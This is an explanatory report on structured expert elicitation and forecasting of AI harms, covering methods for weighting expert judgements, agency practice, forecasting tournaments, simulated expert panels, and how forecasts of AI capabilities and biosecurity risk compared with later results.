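The geometric mean of odds treats a disagreement between 0.1% and 1% as about as important as one between 1% and 10%, which suits very small probabilities. It also fits well with Bayes' rule, because the panel's estimate is the same whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their answers are combined. Suppose all three experts accept new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The geometric mean gives 12% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 27% if the experts update first and 43% if the analyst updates the panel's combined estimate of 7.0%. The weakness of the geometric mean is that one very low estimate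 can greatly reduce the panel's estimate, and an estimate of zero reduces it to zero.

If the agency would act on a probability of 5%, it would act under the mean but not under the other two rules. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can therefore determine the decision. Hemming and colleagues note that analysts rarely test whether their choice of average was a good one. Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues (2024) write in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* that every choice has some undesirable implication, so the agency has no neutral rule to fall back on. The mean is probably the safest starting point for a danger that only one expert may have understood, provided the agency also publishes the separate answers. Whichever rule it uses, the agency should choose it before collecting the answers.

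Combining ranges raises a similar problem. Suppose one expert is almost sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and another is almost sure that it lies between 90 and 100. IDEA usually averages the lower limits and the upper limits, which gives a range of 45 to 55, though both experts think the quantity almost certainly lies outside it. Cooke's model averages the probabilities instead, which puts half of the combined probability between 0 and 10 and half between 90 and 100. This describes the disagreement better but is harder to summarise in a headline.

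### How agencies have used these methods

Nuclear regulators faced the problem of missing data decades ago, because very few reactors have had a severe accident. NUREG-1150, a study the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed in 1990, estimated the risk of such accidents at five American power plants. Critics of a 1987 draft had objected to its informal use of expert opinion, so the commission repeated that part of the work with a formal procedure. It chose the uncertain questions that mattered most to the results and recruited panels that included people from the nuclear industry, national laboratories and universities. The experts had training in probability and time to do their own analysis. They presented their reasoning to one another, and specialists then interviewed each expert separately. The commission averaged the answers with equal weights and used the resulting distributions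 in its model of the plants.

The experts estimated specific quantities, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, instead of having to guess the overall risk of a disaster. The model combined these estimates with data about equipment. Other engineers could then challenge a single estimate and see how much the final result changed. Cooke and colleagues mention that the commission and the European Union also used Cooke's model in work on nuclear safety later in the 1990s.

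EFSA divides the work among three groups. The risk assessment working group first checks which uncertain quantities matter enough to need formal treatment. A steering group then defines the exact question and selects the experts and the method. A separate elicitation group questions the experts. Its members should have no position on the answer, and for a controversial question EFSA highly recommends using a neutral outsider. Experts must be able to declare conflicts of interest, and the final report records how the organisers chose the panel and the results of each step.

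EFSA allows the Sheffield method, Delphi or Cooke's model, depending on the experts and the budget. EFSA's *Minutes of the 21st web-meeting of the Working Group* (2014) list a trial of the Sheffield method in animal health, Delphi in plant health and Cooke's model in biological hazards. Health agencies have no agreed method either, and Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*. Agencies often don't follow the full procedure. Sahlin and colleagues report that EFSA's working groups frequently use a "semi-formal" version, in which their members act as the experts and may give approximate probabilities. This is much cheaper, but it means that the people who write the agency's opinion also supply the evidence for it.

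### What AI makes harder

Good calibration questions about AI harms are scarce. EFSA advises at least ten for each discipline, so a panel of AI researchers, virologists and terrorism specialists would need at least thirty. Questions about the unpublished results of laboratory trials would be more relevant than questions about models' future test scores. Test-score questions are easy to write, but someone who answers them well may know little about whether a novice could use the models to do harm. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before studies of uplift in cybersecurity, which would test their own estimates in a similar way.

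There are few such trials, and ten questions about one trial are a poor substitute for ten unrelated questions, because Cooke's test assumes that the answers are independent. An expert who overestimates how useful models are to novices would probably get all ten wrong, and one who happened to be right about that trial would score better than they deserved. A good score can also go out of date, since an expert who understood the models of 2025 may misjudge later ones.

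If an agency cannot find enough calibration questions, it can still test whether reviewers are paying attention. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after deliberately falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that the expert was not simply deferring to the researchers, but the test involved only one person and provides little evidence about whether the other nine probabilities were accurate.

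Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm well, and estimating a single risk model took experts up to a month of part-time work, according to Murray and colleagues. Murray's team has therefore also tried using language models as simulated experts, each with a different invented background. Five simulated experts that run on one model probably share many of its mistakes, so an agency should not count their agreement as five separate opinions.

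Many of the best-informed people work for the companies that the agency would regulate, so excluding them would remove most of the knowledge about unreleased models. EFSA does not automatically exclude industry. An example panel on contaminated food in its guidance includes employees of a transport company and a food processor, along with a professor and a border inspector. But EFSA warns that elicitation is not designed to solve hidden conflicts, and advises organisers to reconsider the panel if they expect strategic answers.

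EFSA suggests that Cooke's model avoids this problem because its scoring encourages experts to state their true opinions. It does so for the calibration questions, but the score does not depend on the answers the agency needs. A company's expert could answer the calibration questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then understate the danger of the company's product. Mixing the two kinds of question would help only if the experts could not tell them apart, and they usually can when one kind concerns an unprecedented harm.

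An agency could instead ask company staff to supply facts and answer the panel's questions without giving their own estimates. EFSA's example includes two specialist advisers in a similar role. If company staff give estimates, the agency should show the combined result with and without those estimates. It should apply the same rule to campaigners and to researchers whose funding depends on the risk being serious.

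People also disagree about who counts as an expert on AI harm. Machine learning researchers understand how the models work but may know little about how attackers behave, and the reverse is often true of weapons specialists. *Superforecasters*, generalists who have forecast accurately in tournaments, may be better at stating probabilities but have to learn the subject from others. Murray and colleagues have these forecasters question the specialists' reasoning during the discussion, which uses the forecasters' skill without treating them as authorities on malware.

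Experts also partly select themselves. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk from AI is negligible is unlikely to spend a career studying it, so a panel of specialists in that risk will tend to give high estimates. A panel of engineers who build AI products may tend to give low ones for a similar reason. An agency can publish its selection criteria before inviting anyone and let both sides of the dispute nominate members. It should then report each group's answers separately. If AI researchers say 10% and biosecurity specialists say 0.5%, knowing which step in the chain of events they disagree about is more useful than the combined figure, because the agency may be able to commission a study of that step.

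## How accurate has structured expert judgement been?

Cooke's classical model, a method for collecting expert judgement, has an unusually detailed accuracy record because every study that uses it includes calibration questions.

### Cooke's model on questions with known answers

Between 2006 and March 2015, analysts applied the model in 33 studies for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. An agency that relies on a single adviser will therefore usually get unreliable ranges.

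Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the model's performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. They scored each combined panel as if it were one expert. Performance weights did better in every study but one. However, the comparison favours performance weights because it was *in-sample*, meaning the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

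Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tried a stricter test. He left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the new combination predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur 21% of the time. Other researchers later extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

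Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have done equally badly, so they get equal weight and the panel gives tails a 50% chance. Now leave out one of the tails. The remaining tosses contain an extra head, which makes the first expert look four times as good as the second. The panel's new probability of tails is

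0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%

Leaving out a tail shifts the panel's prediction towards heads, although the result it then has to predict is a tail. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error. The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it because its experts are nearly tied, which is when one answer changes their weights most.

Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible split and averaged the results. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke developed the method and so has an interest in the result, but Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier tested 62 studies and found that performance weights did better in 45.

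Performance-weighted panels had the advantage because their ranges were narrower. On the questions held back for testing, they had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy score of equally weighted panels, but about twice the information. A study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for testing, and two are seldom enough to show that ranges are too narrow. When Colson and Cooke used half the questions for testing, performance weights did better in 22 studies, although weights based on only the other half are less reliable. An agency that is mainly worried about missing a harm should also look at the equally weighted result, because its wider ranges are less likely to exclude the true value.

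Performance weights helped most when the panel included at least one accurate expert. When at least one expert passed the accuracy test at the usual 5% threshold, the performance-weighted panel scored on average 54% higher than the equally weighted one, compared with 14% when none did.

The 33 studies are also evidence against averaging the experts' lower limits and, separately, their upper limits, which is what analysts using IDEA usually do. Ranges produced this way failed the accuracy test in 18 of them.

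### Delphi and IDEA

There is less evidence on the accuracy of Delphi and IDEA. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of estimates from people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two and about equal in two. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence of how well specialists would estimate an unfamiliar risk.

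In a 2018 test of IDEA, Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people, divided into eight groups, to predict 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This supports using a panel and letting its members revise their answers after discussion, but it does not show that IDEA is more accurate than Delphi or Cooke's model.

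### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test that included AI began in 2022 with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for well-reasoned written explanations.

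By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
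| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results may be only weak evidence that the experts understand AI better, because they probably have the same main cause, which is that AI in general improved faster than either group expected. Treated as a single observation, using each group's average probability, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, an agency could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

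The climate questions are another reason for caution. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' success may therefore partly reflect a tendency among experts to be optimistic about their own field.

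Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile.

But the medians did not beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that assumed no change. These formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. An agency should therefore compare a panel's answer with a trend line whenever it has data for one. It has no such data for a harm without precedent, and a forecast of no change would be wrong if that harm occurred.

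### What a good record does not tell an agency

The two groups disagreed much more about the distant future. A summary Hadshar co-wrote with the institute gives their median estimates of the probability that, by 2100, AI will cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The estimates were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, they were 2.13% and 12%.

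Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of this gap. In a later survey, participants estimated the extinction risk if *artificial general intelligence* arrives by 2070. The term here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform society just as deeply. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. The groups also disagreed about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

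The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower estimates. These results give an agency no reason to prefer one side's view of extinction because of that side's record. They are only weak evidence that no relationship exists, because there were few questions, many had nothing to do with AI, and participants differed little in skill.

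Even a much longer record of short-range forecasts might not show whose long-range forecasts are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 3% and another at 0.38%, but both give the same probabilities for next year's test scores. Whatever the scores turn out to be, they will give no reason to favour either extinction estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found something close to this in the tournament. People who were strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones.

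The groups' short-run disagreement was over AI test scores, and the results bear on only one step of the argument. Faster progress makes it more likely that very capable systems will exist by 2100, but it provides little evidence about whether those systems would try to kill people or be able to.

A good track record justifies giving more weight to someone's next forecast of the same kind, but it is uncertain how far that record carries over to other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million forecasts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecasters predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

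The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to reward forecasts for those years, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will say. The best fifth of AI experts on this measure put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is a poor reason to adopt the lower figure, because the group had only five people and nobody knows whether people who predict opinions well also predict events in 2100 well. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they predicted one another's answers, which may be easy in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

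Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Self-selection may also have contributed to the disagreement. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

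The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. An agency could ask any panel that disagrees this much for such questions, because the answers would give it some evidence about the long-term risk.

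Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which organisers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but an agency that needs to know whether a risk is 0.1% or 0.0001% should ask for both.

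### A continuing panel and a misreported question

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute asks them new questions every month and plans to continue for three years, so that it can score many forecasts from the same people.

Reporting can easily change what a survey figure means. In one early result, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that this scenario most closely matched reality.

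The answer to that question is a forecast of a vote share. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it, and a 77% chance that nobody will, might give the same answer. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The panel also only had to choose the closest of the scenarios offered, so it could choose "rapid" even if many of that scenario's details had not come true. After readers pointed out these problems, the institute corrected its report. An agency that quotes a survey result should include the exact question.

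The panel's forecasts for mathematics already look too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. That is consistent with a 60% forecast, but it happened 14 years before the panel's deadline. The least confident quarter of experts had given a chance of 30% or less and the most confident quarter 81% or more, so the result was at least 2.7 times as likely under the most confident quarter's forecasts as under the least confident quarter's.

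Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared its hardest tier saturated.

The panel still expected much slower progress in the long run. In April and May 2026 it predicted when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, but those results do not refute the dates, because the question covers all mainly non-physical occupations.

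### Forecasts of 2025

A different group forecast AI test scores well over a single year. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI in 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened. The respondents were not typical of experts. They had found the survey mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

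| Measure | Value at the time | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified score (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld score (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
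| Americans who called technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were fairly accurate, except in cybersecurity. The forecasts of revenue and public concern, which are closer to what a regulator needs to know, were much worse. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on these effects to extrapolate from. If so, an agency that starts collecting regular data on fraud or job losses will improve later forecasts as well as its knowledge of current harms.

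The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. But because OpenAI sets the rating, the question was partly about how the company would choose to describe its product. Agencies that use forecasts should prefer questions whose outcomes aren't decided by an interested party.

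### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast many short-term events about as well as skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. In the summer of 2026, the gap was 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more forecasters does not help if most of them are poor.

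The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found, in July 2026, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate their performance since then. Some questions come from prediction markets, where a system can score well by staying close to the market price it is given. No forecaster on the benchmark has demonstrably beaten that price.

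These contests use questions whose answers are known within weeks or months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. They are good evidence that an agency can use AI for forecasts of that kind. They do not show whether AI can estimate the probability that an attacker with a given model would succeed, which nobody can observe directly.

### Simulated expert panels

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried to use language models to produce estimates of this second kind. They gave several copies of a model different invented backgrounds and put them through the Delphi procedure, with another copy as the organiser. A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months, while a simulated one is quick enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

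Because the true probabilities of harm are unknown, Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on AI systems' scores in three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score, gave the panel the others, and asked for the missing one. For panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 when the average of the other scores was used as the guess. The estimates became much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the panels had been using what they knew about particular systems.

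The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. This is a serious weakness for regulators, who most need an estimate when a new model surpasses all earlier ones. Predicting a missing test score is also easier than estimating how often criminals will attack.

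Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts, including Murray and colleagues' work on cybersecurity. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts. In a ransomware study, they traced one consistent difference to an ambiguous question, and the gap closed when they reworded it. They already knew the human answers, so the better match is weak evidence of accuracy. The result does suggest that simulated panels would be useful for finding ambiguous questions before an agency takes up experts' time.

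Agreement between simulated and human experts is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. A language model is trained on papers, reports and online arguments, many of which the same experts wrote or read. If specialists have overlooked a route to harm, the model's answers may omit it too. If worried people write most of the text about a risk, the model may repeat their estimates, as a self-selected panel would. Lorenz and Fritz chose two cybersecurity studies that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers but could still have learned the assumptions behind them.

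Enlarging a simulated panel adds little, because its members share the mistakes of the model they run on. If the errors of any two members of a panel have a correlation of *ρ*, and each member is equally accurate, then averaging *n* members is only as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred provide only slightly more. The formula also applies to human experts who have all read the same few papers. Using models from several companies would probably lower the correlation, though these models learn from much of the same text. It would also help with a conflict of interest, since an agency should not rely on a developer's model to estimate how dangerous that developer's products are.

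## What have expert panels said about AI harms, and how did they do when tested?

Several panels have estimated the harms of AI, and researchers have since measured the answers to a few of their questions. The largest panel gave the most alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, fraud, weapons and environmental damage. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions.

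This was a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed every round. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carried on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for four of the risks they rated most severe.

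| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even if precautions were taken. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so each expert imagined a different set. The gap between the two columns therefore does not estimate what any particular law would achieve.

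### A 10% chance of what?

A risk counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. One panellist thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate comes to $100 billion, so this panellist could rate discrimination as highly likely to be catastrophic without expecting anything like a million deaths.

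Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year. They did not adjust the "severe" level to match, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

Another panellist asked whether to count all harm involving AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. An agency needs the second figure, the marginal risk. If some experts estimated total harm and others estimated marginal risk, the average of their estimates doesn't measure either.

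An average of 10% could also mean that every expert said 10%, or that one in ten said 91% and the rest said 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities they give a 95% interval of 17% to 26%, which describes how much the average would vary across samples of similar people, not how far those people might be wrong.

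Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the panel's figures to infer a high overall probability of catastrophe, because the panel never estimated one and the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap, since a weapon designed with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk.

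Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Yet they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and they cite guidelines for dams. Engineers can check dam-risk estimates against past dam failures, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. An agency that applies a dam-safety limit to these averages is therefore treating them as calibrated frequencies, which Saeri and colleagues say they are not.

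### Who was on the panel, and did they change their minds?

Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people found in a database or recommended by colleagues, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other panellists came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, so nobody can calculate a response rate for them.

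Only 20% of the experts invited responded, so the answers of the other 80% could have changed the result a lot. If the 163 respondents put a risk at 20% on average, and the 663 others would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would have been 8%. The others might instead have given higher estimates than the respondents, but Saeri and colleagues think it possible that people who volunteer for such surveys are more worried than other experts.

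The panellists rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise. Only 34 rated environmental harm, while 163 rated AI systems' lack of transparency. The evidence is mixed on whether specialists exaggerate the risks in their own subject. When all the panellists named the three risks that concerned them most, people's overreliance on AI came eighth of the 24. But its severity rating, which came only from those who claimed expertise in it, ranked 20th.

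Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed the panel charts of the earlier answers, the comments, and summaries of those comments, some written by AI. They don't report how far the answers moved between rounds in either their main text or their account of the methods. The survey form also filled in each expert's previous answers automatically, so an expert who left an answer unchanged may have reconsidered it carefully or just clicked through. The data are public, so an agency could check whether answers changed before describing the result as a considered consensus.

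### A capability that arrived years early

In 2025 a smaller panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters answered a much narrower question for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

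The Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks is much higher. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, or 15 times the 0.3% estimate. But the two panels may not disagree, because the Delphi category also includes cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, and the Delphi figure is a mean while the 0.3% is a median.

The institute then asked how the estimate would change if language models reached certain abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. On that assumption, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.5%. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it in April 2025.

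It would be easy to conclude that the annual risk is therefore 1.5%. But consider what someone who gave both figures must have believed. Let *p* be the chance that models would pass by early 2026, the date the question specified, and let *r* be the risk if they did not:

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* cannot be negative, *p* cannot be more than 20%. Such a person would have considered an early pass surprising, and may have imagined a world in which AI had raced ahead in every respect, including practical help for amateurs. The 1.5% belongs to that imagined world. A model that passes the test without being much use in a laboratory would justify a smaller increase. (These are group medians, so the two figures may come from different people.)

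If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert on the panel put the annual risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These estimates are useful for comparing policies, but nobody has tested them.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

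One trial tested whether good scores turn into practical help. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, it was the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of harmless tasks without guidance. They randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

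For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The table gives the median forecasts. The 30 biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
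| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

As a group, the forecasters expected about 21 successes among the people with AI, but there were four. They also expected AI to raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points. The trial had too few successes to measure the effect precisely, but its results are consistent only with effects ranging from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 7.

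The forecasts look better in relative terms. Their medians imply that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success by 2.25. The trial does not rule out that figure, because the 95% interval that Hong and colleagues calculated for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is much stronger evidence that novices rarely succeed than that AI makes no difference to them.

Virologists did worst, but mostly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. Perhaps people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was an increase of about 40%, close to the virologists' figure. That estimate is uncertain, and they chose the analysis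 after seeing the data. There were only 17 virologists, so an agency should not conclude much about virologists in general. But it could still learn to ask them separately how often novices succeed without AI and how much AI changes that.

### Why the risk estimates barely moved

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

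Revising the estimate so little may have been reasonable, even for people whose forecasts had been so far out. The definition includes accidental leaks from laboratories, and skilled scientists could also cause an outbreak. The trial provides little evidence about either. If a forecaster had attributed a third of the 0.3% to novices with AI and cut that share to zero after the trial, the total would fall only to 0.2%. An agency that sees only the total cannot tell whether a forecaster changed their mind completely about one route or hardly reacted.

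Other answers are harder to reconcile. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. On that assumption, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. Yet the same group had expected 27% to succeed with AI in the real trial, and had put the risk at only 0.3%. The imagined trial had a larger relative gain, and group medians need not be consistent with one another. Still, many of them had probably not connected their view of the trial with their view of the risk.

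The 0.3% is also puzzling because the earlier panel had forecast that annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once a model matched the top team of virologists. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, o3 had already done so, yet the new group still gave 0.3%. The groups were different, and the new survey defined the outbreak slightly more broadly. Even so, an agency should be careful about writing a rule around a conditional forecast, such as "if models pass this test, the risk is five times higher", because experts may no longer believe the forecast when the condition comes true.

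### How much weight the trial can bear

METR (2026) published the reflections of one of the trial's senior authors, who considers the result informative but warns against relying on it alone. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For instance, about 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. The trial also covered only novices. It is harder to study whether AI helps expert teams design something new, because such teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define.

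AI may have helped participants more than the main result shows. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the group with AI. If AI helps people get further before they fail, more of them might have finished in a longer trial. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of the failures to wrong advice from the models. They also checked participants' notebooks for one task and found that only about half as many people had been following a workable plan as the original analysis indicated.

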